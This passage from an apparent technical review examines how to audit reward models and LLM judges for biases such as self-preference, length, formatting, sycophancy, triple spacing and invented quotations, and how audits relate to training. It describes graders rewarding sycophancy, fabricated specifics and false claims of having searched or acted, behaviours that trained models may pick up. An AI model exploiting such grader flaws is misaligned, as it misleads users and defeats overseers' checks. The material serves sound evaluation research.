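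Other results fit either explanation. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same set of conversations. Llama's DBG score fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points, and Qwen's fell from 2.1 to 1.1. The shared training probably made each model's answers more predictable to the other, but also harder to tell apart. Roytburg and colleagues got nearly the same results when they left out replacement answers from the judge's own model family. The measured preference should have grown if familiarity were the main cause and answers from a model's own family were especially predictable to it. But they didn't measure perplexity, so this is only weak evidence against familiarity.

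To tell the explanations apart, an auditor could match answers on perplexity as well as quality. If familiarity is the whole cause, the judge's preference for its own answers will disappear. The auditor would need some unpredictable answers from the judge and some predictable ones from other models. Sampling the judge at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen, can produce the unpredictable answers.

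The judge may recognise its own work by its perplexity, so matching answers on perplexity could remove self-recognition too. The auditor should also ask the judge, in a separate session, which answers it wrote. If familiarity causes the preference, the judge will favour predictable answers even when it attributes them to another model. If self-recognition causes it, the judge will favour the answers it claims as its own over others of the same quality and perplexity.

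The auditor could also leave the answers unchanged and tell the judge that it wrote one of them, chosen at random. A preference for the answer labelled as its own would show that being told who wrote an answer can affect its verdicts, but not that it works out authorship when the answers are anonymous, as they were in these experiments.

If a judge favours its own answers because it is told who wrote them, removing the names may be enough to fix the problem. If it favours them because the text is familiar, removing the names won't help. A judge from another company may also have the same preference if its training made similar text predictable.

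## What matched tests show about length, style and sycophancy

Length, formatting and agreement with the user can all make a response better, so an auditor needs a standard for how much a grader should favour them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used human judgments as the standard, showing people the same pairs of responses as the graders. They tested five traits: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user or flattering them) and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones).

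### Five traits and a human baseline

GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote its answer to have more of the trait, and then rewrote that version to have less of it. The graders compared the two rewrites, as in RATE's double-rewriting method. In the paper's example of jargon, a plain remark that exercise helps keep blood pressure healthy becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

Each trait had 100 queries. For length, structure and jargon, these were single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy queries expressed an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, because a response can only agree with a user who has taken a position. The vagueness queries were about research on language processing, where a good answer should be specific.

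Three people judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority decided. Crowd workers judged the pairs for four of the traits. The vagueness pairs required expertise, so three of the paper's authors, who knew what the study was testing, judged them. The graders were four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro). All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, published by Skywork, so they are not independent cases.

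The paper uses two measures. Let $M_i$ be 1 if the grader prefers the version of pair $i$ with more of the trait, and 0 otherwise. Let $H_i$ be the same for the human majority. Then

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |M_i - H_i|.$$

Skew is how often the grader chooses the version with more of the trait. The auditor compares this rate with how often people choose that version. Miscalibration is how often the grader and the human majority disagree about a pair.

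The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The gaps are 26 and 27 percentage points. An auditor without the human verdicts would have seen a bias towards length but none towards jargon, because the reward models scored the jargon version higher slightly less than half the time.

The reward models also chose the vague version in about 61% of pairs, much more often than people did. They chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. On sycophancy, they chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people did, while the LLM judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The LLM judges also differed strongly from people on length and vagueness.

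The reward models' miscalibration averaged 39.4% across five traits. It was over 50% for vagueness and jargon, 41% for sycophancy and about 15% for structure.

Part of the difference in disagreement between jargon and structure comes from how strongly people and reward models favored one option overall. If both had kept their overall preferences but their choices on individual pairs had been unrelated, they would have disagreed on about 49% of the jargon pairs and 19% of the structure pairs. Disagreement on structure was low mostly because both nearly always chose the list, so it isn't strong evidence that the reward models can identify when a list is appropriate.

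Noise in the human verdicts also raises miscalibration. If 60% of people would prefer one response, the majority in a panel of three will choose it only 65% of the time. A grader that always picked the response most people prefer would have a miscalibration of 35% on such pairs, although Bharadwaj and colleagues treat zero as the ideal. Their agreement statistics imply that about one in six of the majority verdicts on length was unanimous, compared with more than half of those on vagueness.

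Skew is more informative here because it compares averages. People reached a majority on 89 of the length pairs, so the human figure of 33.7% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The 26-point gap is too large to be sampling error in the human verdicts alone.

The pairs may still differ in more than the named trait. In the printed example of vagueness, the vague answer is a series of short points with headings, while the specific one is prose. Since the reward models scored structured answers much higher, the vague answer may have won because of its headings. The paper also prints the same instruction for removing structure as for removing agreeable language. This may be a copying mistake, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the "less structured" versions could have kept their lists.

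Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the Skywork training data to see where the preferences might come from. When only one of two responses was structured, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, although the crowd workers in the controlled test usually rejected jargon. The results may differ because technical terms in ordinary responses often accompany real expertise, whereas the rewriter added only the terms. A reward model trained on the ordinary responses could learn to reward the terms themselves.

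### Style against correctness

Pairs with the same content can show that a grader likes lists, but they can't show whether it likes them enough to choose a wrong answer. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests this by crossing correctness with style, so that correct and incorrect answers both appear in plainer and more polished versions. Suppose a reward model starts every answer at 5 points, adds 2 for being correct and adds 3 for polish:

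| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 10 |
| Wrong | 5 | 8 |

When both answers have the same style, the correct one always wins by 2 points, so these comparisons don't reveal the reward model's preference for polish. That preference is strong enough that the polished wrong answer beats the plain correct one by 8 points to 7. Comparing the polished correct answer with the plain wrong one makes the reward model look better than it is, because 3 points of the 5-point margin come from polish.

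*RM-Bench* tested nearly 40 reward models and concluded that even the best struggled to beat chance when style interfered. Later results are only a little better. Liu and colleagues tested five open reward models in 2026 on the benchmark's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The models chose the correct answer 52.5% of the time on average. Scores ranged from 44.6%, for a model based on Mistral-7B, to 60.0%, for the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2. All five are small, so larger graders may do better.

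A reward model that scores near 50% may be guessing, or it may distinguish correct answers from wrong ones every time but reward polish about as much as correctness, so that style wins on half of the questions. Comparing answers in the same style would distinguish the two cases, because a model that guesses would still score about 50%.

A perfect score wouldn't rule out a hidden preference either, because the hard comparisons detect only preferences large enough to outweigh a mistake. In the example, a polish bonus of 1.9 points would never outweigh the 2 points for correctness, but it would decide every comparison between equally correct answers.

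*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* uses the same kind of conflict in its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, which covers more traits and tests LLM judges as well as reward models. For each trait, the researchers took 500 pairs of responses in which people had preferred one response to the other. For traits such as length and formatting, a language model removed the trait from the better response and added it to the worse one. The researchers kept only the rewritten pairs in which a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still preferred the originally better response. This left 291 pairs for length, 304 for attractive formatting and 295 for sycophancy.

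The benchmark measures the bias sensitivity rate, which is the percentage of a grader's initially correct verdicts that become incorrect after the rewriting. Starting from correct verdicts helps to separate bias from ignorance. If a grader makes a mistake because it thinks the square root of 36 is 7, that isn't evidence of a formatting preference.

| Grader | Length | Formatting | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
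| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 39.7% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 38.2% | 35.2% | 19.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 22.2% | 46.8% | 13.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5% | 20.4% | 13.7% |

The last three graders are reward models of the same size. In the formatting tests, the newer Skywork model reversed fewer than half as many correct verdicts as the older one, which the paper attributes to more and better preference data. Accuracy on unmodified pairs doesn't predict these differences well. The Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reward model and the newer Skywork model both scored 83% on those pairs, but their sensitivity across all the traits tested was 23.3% and 11.4%, respectively.

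The rate somewhat overstates bias, because rewriting can change a close verdict for reasons unrelated to the trait. Across all traits, the newer Skywork model changed 288 verdicts from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right. The difference is not quite significant (McNemar's test, $p = 0.056$) and amounts to only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, so most of its reversals probably reflect the traits.

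But the net change may underestimate the bias, because the researchers kept only pairs that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged correctly after rewriting. This favours cases where the rewriter happened to make the better response more obviously better. The reward models' scores give some further evidence. The newer Skywork model's average margin in favour of the better response fell 7%, from 9.15 to 8.54 points.

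The older Skywork model in the table is also one of the four that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. Those four agreed with people on structure about as well as anyone could expect, yet the Skywork model reversed nearly half of its correct verdicts when the worse response had better formatting. These results are compatible, because people and reward models may both prefer a list when the content is the same, while reward models give it too much weight when the content is worse. People might also choose the better-formatted but worse response. JudgeBiasBench can't rule this out because nobody collected new human verdicts on the rewritten pairs.

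### Agreement with the user

Research on sycophancy in graders began with the data they learn from. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the response matches the user's beliefs. They used logistic regression on these features to predict which response people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. No single feature changed the predicted probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful responses.

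This regression controls for truthfulness only as GPT-4 labelled it. If users are usually right, errors in those labels would inflate the estimated preference for agreeing with them, as noise in any primary score does.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2. In each prompt, the user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model scored a sycophantic response higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the truthful response also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic one, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time.

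The 95% partly reflects a preference for fuller answers, since the bare correction gave no details. The sycophantic responses were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had generated 4,096 candidates for each misconception and used a related reward model to pick the best. They wanted to test how reliably a truthful response beats a convincing false one, so they did not match the responses on quality.

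The 45% may reflect factual errors as well as sycophancy. The researchers classed misconceptions as harder the more likely Claude 2 rated them to be true. A reward model trained on similar data could make the same errors and prefer the false answer whatever the user believes. Crowd workers, who had no internet access, also chose the truthful response less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

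Matching on correctness can't isolate a grader's preference for agreement within a single prompt, because a response that agrees with the user is correct exactly when the user is right. The auditor therefore never finds two equally correct responses where only one agrees with the user.

Suppose a grader gives 4 points for a correct answer and 1 point for agreeing with the user. When the user is right, responses that agree score 5 points more than those that disagree. When the user is wrong, they score 3 points less. An auditor who tested only mistaken users would conclude that the grader penalizes agreement, while one who tested only correct users would estimate the preference for agreement at 5 points. Averaging the two gaps gives the true preference of 1 point. To measure both gaps, the auditor can use questions with known answers and choose at random whether the user suggests the right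 answer or a wrong one. The calculation assumes that the grader gives correctness the same weight in both cases.

Another solution is to keep the responses the same and change what the user believes. Let $x$ be a question without any opinion, and $x'$ the same question with the user suggesting a wrong answer. Let $y_w$ be a response that gives the wrong answer and $y_c$ a response that gives the correct one. The preference for agreement is

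$$\big[r(x', y_w) - r(x', y_c)\big] - \big[r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_c)\big].$$

Both brackets contain the same two texts, so the effects of length, style and correctness cancel. Any difference in the general level of reward between the two prompts also cancels. In the example, the first bracket is −3 and the second is −4, so the difference is 1 point. The method misses a preference for flattering language, because the responses have to make sense after both prompts and so can't include phrases like "you're right".

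Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap between agreeing and accurate responses only on prompts where the user had expressed a view. For each prompt, they sampled 64 responses under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored them with three open reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

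The reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts, and the 30–40% is hard to interpret without the neutral comparison. On some prompts, the reward model may not have been able to identify the right answer. On others, it may have scored replies higher for the warmer style that the first instruction encouraged. The paper acknowledges this possibility, since it did not control for length or sentiment. Agreement also meant different things across prompts. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no error to correct.

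The measured gap predicted how selection would change sycophancy. As the reward model picked the best from a larger number of responses, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and fell on the others. Sharma and colleagues had found that selection with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured, but that two kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

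The mathematical part of the 2026 analysis traces the gap back to the people who compare responses. Let $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$ be the probability that a rater prefers an agreeing response $y_1$ to a correcting response $y_0$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with unlimited data, the agreeing responses have the higher average reward exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right] > 0,$$

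where the average is over random pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response. It isn't enough that raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose 60% of them prefer the agreeing response in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% do in the tenth, perhaps because it endorses something dangerous. The agreeing response wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, so the reward model will give agreement a slightly lower average reward.

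Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also compares the responses, as often happens when a chatbot asks its users for feedback. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it.

On questions of opinion, where agreement can't be confused with correctness, the LLM judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favored agreement much more than people did. One of those judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reversed only 8% of its correct verdicts in JudgeBiasBench's sycophancy test. If Claude shares the judges' high average preference for agreement, that preference determines its choice between similar responses but rarely outweighs a clear difference in quality.

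### How much of the length effect is an artefact

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of length correlations in RLHF. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite it for the finding that response length correlates with the preference labels in training data. Reber and colleagues later argued from results with RATE, a rewriting method, that raw comparisons may have exaggerated length bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used RATE and still found that reward models chose the longer version nearly twice as often as people did.

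RATE estimates the average change in score from lengthening a response, and an effect of zero counts as no bias. The comparison with people instead tests whether the grader favors length more than they do. If people dislike padding and it doesn't change a reward model's scores, the first method finds no bias and the second finds a large one. For length, the reward models were 10 points above an even split and people were 16 points below it, so most of the 26-point gap comes from people's preference for shorter responses.

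The statistics also differ. Skew measures how often the longer version wins, not by how much, so a tiny but consistent bonus for length can produce a high skew and a negligible average effect.

What the rewriter adds to make a response longer also matters. In one example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the longer answer about exercise gains some information, such as a recommendation of 30 minutes a day, and a lot of stilted technical language. A reward model might score it higher for the information or the jargon, while people might reject it because it is tiring to read. Human judgments of the same texts help because any damage the rewriter does affects people's choices too, but they don't show which changes raised the reward model's score.

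Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of graders, because length bias varies between reward models. RATE found little length bias in ArmoRM and OffsetBias, which Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test. In JudgeBiasBench, length reversed between 12.5% and 38.2% of the correct verdicts of seven reward models, depending on the model, though all seven had about 8 billion parameters.

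Tests on unedited responses don't rely on a rewriter. Liu and colleagues tested five reward models on pairs where Arena voters had preferred the shorter response. Before any correction, the models agreed with the voters in 20.3%, 22.9%, 34.1%, 36.2% and 50.7% of cases. At first sight, four of them seem to strongly prefer longer responses.

However, the way these pairs were selected lowers the scores. Suppose that in 70% of all Arena pairs, 65% of people would prefer the longer response, and that in the other 30%, 65% would prefer the shorter one. Many of the votes for a shorter response would then come from the minority in pairs where most people prefer the longer one. A reward model that always chose the more popular response would agree with only 44% of the votes in the test, so a score of 50.7% is not a sign of bias.

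The lowest scores are harder to explain this way. Assuming the same level of disagreement among voters, a reward model that always picked the more popular response would score 20% only if the longer response were the more popular one in nearly nine out of ten pairs. Arena's regression found that voters' preference for length was much weaker than that, so at least two of the reward models probably favour length, or something that accompanies it such as lists, more than people do.

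## Searching for preferences nobody suspected

Researchers already suspected that reward models favoured length, formatting and flattery when they tested for those traits. Matching, regression and rewriting all require the auditor to name a trait first, so that each response can be labelled as having it or lacking it. OpenAI did not discover that a reward favoured the word "goblin" until users had complained about the model's manner and a researcher happened to notice the word.

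In automated search, a language model reads scored responses and proposes features that might explain the scores. Many proposals will be wrong, so the auditor needs a quick test to screen hundreds of them and a strict test for the few that pass.

### Proposing and refining candidates

Wang and colleagues built a search of this kind and ran it on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork-V2-8B), which at the time topped RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. They wrote 20 topics by hand, such as Python debugging and requests to affirm a conspiracy theory, and used a language model to generate user prompts for each. They searched each topic separately because a reward model may favour a trait only in answers to one kind of request.

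Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model then saw several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and listed features that were more common at one end of the ranking. The researchers did not tell it that they were looking for reward model biases, because it might have repeated biases described in its training data. They also reversed the scores so that the answers with the highest rewards appeared to be the worst, which made it look for faults in answers that the reward model preferred. The search merged similar features and kept 64 per topic.

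To test a trait $A$, a rewriter adds it to sampled responses. The search then calculates two numbers:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{A=1}) - r(x, y_{A=0})\big], \qquad J(A) = P(\text{gold judge prefers } y_{A=1} \text{ to } y_{A=0}).$$

Here $y_{A=1}$ and $y_{A=0}$ are versions of a response with and without the trait, $r$ is the reward, and a tie counts as half a win in $J$. The trait counts as a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$. To save money, the search at this stage used only one rewriter and 16 or 32 prompts per round.

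The search discards some of the traits with the lowest $R$ and some of those with the highest $J$. From the rest, it keeps the 16 closest to the Pareto frontier, the set of traits that no other trait beats on both measures. A language model then writes four variations of each of the 16, and the cycle repeats. Five rounds test about 320 traits per topic and leave ten.

### Testing hundreds of traits at once

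If an auditor tests 200 traits at the 5% significance level and none of them affects the grader, about ten will appear significant by chance. If 20 of the 200 do affect it and the test detects 80% of those, the auditor will have about 16 real findings and nine false ones, with no way to tell them apart.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 200 traits, a result must have a $p$-value below 0.00025, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. But it makes real preferences harder to detect. A preference three standard errors above zero would pass an uncorrected one-sided test 91% of the time but the corrected test only 32%.

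An auditor who can tolerate a few false alarms can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $p$-values of $L$ tests from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{\alpha k}{L},$$

where $\alpha$ is the chosen rate. It accepts the $k$ results with the smallest $p$-values. For example, if ten tests give 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.018, 0.024 and five values above 0.2, Bonferroni accepts only the smallest at the 5% level. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts five, because 0.024 is below $0.05 \times 5/10 = 0.025$.

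*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant of this procedure to test 26 reward models under ten alterations. Five alter the prompt, for example by adding typos or an irrelevant web link, and five alter the responses, for example by translating them or replacing words with synonyms. It measures each model's confidence, which is the Bradley–Terry probability the model gives to the response people preferred. To get a $p$-value, it randomly flips the signs of the before-and-after differences many times and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the observed one.

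Their variant replaces the threshold with $\alpha k/(L w_i)$, where $w_i$ is the estimated probability that alteration $i$ has no effect. If $w_i$ is one half, the threshold doubles. This makes real effects easier to detect when they are concentrated in one group of tests, as they were here, where altering responses did more damage than altering prompts.

Skywork-V2-8B's confidence fell significantly under six of the ten alterations to chat data. Translation lowered it most, by 0.55 standard deviations, followed by synonyms at 0.45. Confidence rose when responses became longer or more structured, but the test detects only drops. Zang and colleagues chose all ten alterations in advance, so their method wouldn't have discovered an unexpected trait, but an automated search needs the same kind of correction as theirs.

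Searching many traits also exaggerates the estimated effects of those selected. If none of 320 traits affected the reward and each estimate had a standard error of 0.2 points, the trait with the largest estimate would still appear to add almost 0.6 points. Testing the selected traits on new prompts removes this exaggeration. The correction for multiple comparisons then has to cover only those traits, not the thousands tested during the search.

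Wang and colleagues tested the surviving traits on new prompts twice. In the validation round, a trait had to pass a Bonferroni-corrected test at the 5% level for both the reward model and the judge, with results pooled over three rewriters. The researchers then merged duplicates and removed traits that people might not mind. This left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics.

For the final test, they calculated a separate $p$-value for each rewriter, doubled the middle one, and multiplied it by 17, the number of candidates. The result had to be below 0.01, so at least two of the three rewriters needed a $p$-value under about 0.0003. A quirk of one rewriter therefore couldn't produce a finding, but an accidental change that several rewriters make still could.

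### Biases in Skywork-V2-8B

Ten of the 17 candidate biases were significant for both the reward model and the judge. The 17 included ending a Python answer with "Hope this helps!", pretending to have run a search, and claiming to learn continuously from interactions. The other seven may still be real biases, because the test was strict and a candidate failed if either the reward or the judge's verdicts fell short of significance.

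The most surprising candidate to Wang and colleagues was putting three spaces between words, in answers to questions about politics. None of the sampled responses did this. The search reached it from a single response with a typo:

| Round | Trait | Change in reward | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
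| 2 | Wider gaps than normal from word to word | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces after every word | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The first two traits lowered the reward, so neither was a bias. They probably survived the search because the judge almost never chose responses with them, which put them at one end of the Pareto frontier. A search that kept only traits that raised the reward would have dropped both and never reached triple spacing. The same preference for triple spaces appeared on most, but not all, conversational prompts on other topics that called for plain text.

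The search found another candidate preference using questions about plausible but made-up events. The reward model favoured responses with a short, uncited quotation from a named official or agency. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference for specific invented details that are subtly false but not obviously wrong, and wrote their own description of it. Adding such details raised the reward by an average of 2.52 points (±0.51), but the judge preferred the version with the added details only 15.6% of the time. For a single pair, a 2.52-point lead means the reward model predicts that people would choose the version with invented details about 93% of the time.

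Some of the 2.52 points may be a reward for giving any details at all. In all three examples the paper prints for the quotation trait, the original answer only states that the model can't confirm or provide the information. The researchers told the rewriter not to turn refusals into answers when adding invented details, but a response with details may still look more helpful. An auditor could test this by adding equally specific true statements, such as background facts about the game or newspaper in the question, and comparing the gains.

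The search's description of a bias may therefore be too narrow, or it may refer to something that only accompanies the real cause. Reading the pairs and testing a few rival descriptions can help find a better one.

Wang and colleagues also checked their measurements against formatting preferences reported in earlier research. Of the seven kinds of formatting they tested on 512 varied prompts, Skywork-V2-8B favoured only bold text. This roughly agrees with an earlier study in which another reward model strongly favoured bold text and disfavoured emojis and exclamation marks.

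### How much the search misses

Wang and colleagues tested whether refining candidates over several rounds helps by comparing three searches of 320 traits each. One used five rounds with four variations of each survivor, one used three rounds with eight variations, and one tested all 320 at once and kept the best (best-of-$N$). The five-round search found the strongest and most varied biases, and the single-round search did worst. The researchers ran each search only once, and only six topics produced survivors, so this is weak evidence that more rounds are better.

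They also measured recall, the share of real biases that a search finds, by creating biases themselves. They increased the reward for responses with a certain trait, lowered the stand-in judge's score by the same amount, and added random noise to both. The traits were opening with a word like "Sure", using section headers, and using lists. The language model often proposed the right trait even when the noise was much larger than the added reward. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that it also proposes traits that don't separate high scores from low ones. If it partly lists whatever stands out, identifying the real biases depends mostly on the later tests.

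The proposals were most reliable when a good share of responses had the trait and a good share didn't. Each condition had only ten trials, so even a perfect result would be compatible with a true success rate of 72%. The test also covered only the first step of the search and used three familiar, conspicuous traits, so it provides little evidence about the chance of finding something as odd as triple spaces.

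He et al. rely less on a language model's guesses. They train their explainer to propose traits that change the reward as predicted, both when a rewriter adds them and when it removes them. The trained explainers succeeded in both directions 38% to 48% of the time, depending on the explainer and the reward model, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training.

The method produced six candidate biases from 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. The candidates included padding, repeating the user's details back, and adding precise-looking confidence ranges. But more than half of the explainers' proposals failed the two-way test, so an auditor would need to confirm each candidate separately.

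### Disagreement and equal quality

Requiring the judge to disfavour a trait can lead to a different conclusion about that trait than requiring equal primary scores does.

Suppose a trait makes responses one point worse, and a reward model gives one point for each point of quality plus a 0.6-point bonus for the trait. Adding the trait lowers the reward by 0.4 points, so the search reports no bias. A matched audit compares equally good responses and detects the 0.6-point preference. The search would also miss a trait that the judge slightly prefers, however much the reward model overvalues it. Bold text could easily be such a trait.

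Matching has the opposite weakness. The judge chose triple-spaced responses only 3% of the time in the search, so hardly any would have the same quality rating as a normally spaced version. An auditor who kept only equal-quality pairs would discard nearly all the evidence of this bias. Invented details pose the same problem when the primary score is accuracy, because they make a response less accurate.

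A search could look for both kinds of preference by keeping every trait that raises the reward more than its effect on quality would justify. The search would need a judge that gives scores rather than just choosing a winner, and an estimate of how much each point of quality should raise the reward. It would still miss any bias the judge shares.

### Scoring every one-word answer

If the answer is a single token, an auditor can score every possible answer without needing anyone to propose candidates. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this for ten open reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models had vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including word fragments, code and emojis.

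Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. One, based on Google's Gemma, ranked "love" highest and slurs and words for violence lowest. The other, based on Meta's Llama, ranked "freedom" highest and mostly fragments of code lowest. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "blacks" and "homosexuals", which an auditor might not have thought to test.

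The researchers compared the models with people using a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The users ranked "Black people" at about 203rd out of more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. If the human ranking is treated as a rough primary score, the gap suggests that the models undervalue the term. The researchers suspect that such terms appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected responses used to train reward models. However, the site's users may not be representative, and they saw pictures and answered a differently worded question.

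They also used regression to test whether the models preferred common words, holding each word's positive or negative sentiment fixed. Five of the ten models gave more frequent words significantly higher scores on the "greatest thing" question, and eight did on a question about the worst thing, even though being common doesn't make a word a better answer to either question.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, extended the comparison to 54 versions of the question, using a dictionary of words about agency, such as "success", and communion, such as "friends". For positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The language models underlying these reward models showed the same difference.

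To rule out differences in preference data, the researchers trained reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model on identical comparisons. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Roughly 100,000 comparisons or more seemed necessary to mitigate it. An auditor who finds an unexplained preference therefore can't assume it came from the human choices, and should also test a reward model trained on the same data from a different base model.

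Scoring every token is exhaustive only for very short answers, so it can't reveal a preference for length, lists or invented quotations. The 2025 study used an optimisation method to find longer high-scoring answers, but many were ungrammatical strings with emojis that a trained language model would be unlikely to write.

### Learning the grader's rubric

An auditor can also look for a written rubric that reproduces a reward model's choices. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers describe a method for this called ARGO. It looks for the rubric that minimises

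$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\mathrm{RM}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x),\; P_{\mathrm{judge}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, \text{rubric})\big)\Big].$$

$P_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's probability that response $y_1$ is better than $y_2$, and $P_{\mathrm{judge}}$ is the probability from an LLM judge that follows a rubric. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) between them is zero when they are equal. A language model writes many rubrics, and reinforcement learning rewards it for those that bring the judge's probabilities closer to the reward model's. Each new prompt includes feedback on earlier attempts.

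Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to reward models trained on the choices of two groups, one resembling ordinary ChatGPT users and the other made up of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The first group's rubric listed preferences for concrete output "even if minor inaccuracies", a confident tone, and accepting the user's premise. The experts' rubric penalised invented specifics and false claims to have taken an action, such as sending an email. The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, so their tastes may not account for all of the difference.

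The rubric for a reward model trained to judge the appearance of web pages ranked layout and typography above working functions. In one example, the reward model preferred a page with broken buttons because it looked better. Developers can read this preference in the rubric and decide whether to add a separate reward for functionality.

On the ordinary users' data, rubrics learned from the reward model's scores reached about 76% accuracy on held-out comparisons, while rubrics learned directly from users' choices reached about 64%. Random guessing would get 50%. Even the more accurate rubrics get about a quarter of the comparisons wrong, and these errors could easily include the few comparisons that an unusual preference affects.

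A line in the rubric also doesn't show that the reward model has a hidden preference, because ARGO doesn't hold quality fixed. If confident answers are usually more accurate, "prefers a confident tone" can help the judge match a reward model that scores only accuracy. And the rubric needs to mention only what the judge wouldn't do anyway. If the judge and the reward model overvalue length to the same degree, a rubric that never mentions length can reproduce the reward model's choices perfectly. An auditor can use the rubric's lines as candidates for matched tests, but a missing line isn't evidence that the preference doesn't exist.

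## What an audit does and does not predict about training

An audit measures a grader's preferences on one set of prompts and responses, the audit distribution. A model trained against the grader soon writes different responses, and its training then depends on how the grader scores those. Lamparth and colleagues call this second set the policy-induced distribution, after the reinforcement learning term "policy" for the model in training.

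A preference can be tiny on average in the audit and large after training. Suppose a grader adds 3 points for an invented citation in a long technical answer and nothing for one anywhere else. If 2% of the audited pairs are long technical answers, the average preference is 0.06 points, which few auditors would worry about. If training leads the model to write such answers 40% of the time, the average becomes 1.2 points. Conversely, Skywork-V2-8B's preference for triple spaces would have little effect on a model that never types them. Training can also spread a habit to prompts where no grader rewarded it, as may have happened when ChatGPT mentioned goblins outside the Nerdy personality. An audit of the grader would not reveal that spread.

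### Linear reliance

When an audit finds an unwanted preference, developers often edit the grader. They estimate how strongly the reward depends on the trait and subtract that amount. Lamparth and colleagues call this dependence the linear reliance:

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{aud}}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{aud}}[\Phi\, r].$$

Here $\Phi$ is a list of measured traits (such as length, confidence and sycophancy), $r$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{aud}}$ is an average over the audit distribution. The result $g$ contains each trait's coefficient from a least-squares regression of the reward on all the traits together.

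The simplest repair for trait $i$ replaces $r$ with $r - g_i\phi_i$, where $\phi_i$ is the amount of the trait in the response. If the auditor repeats the regression on the same responses, the coefficient for trait $i$ is exactly zero and the others are unchanged. The repair therefore passes this audit by construction, regardless of its effect on training.

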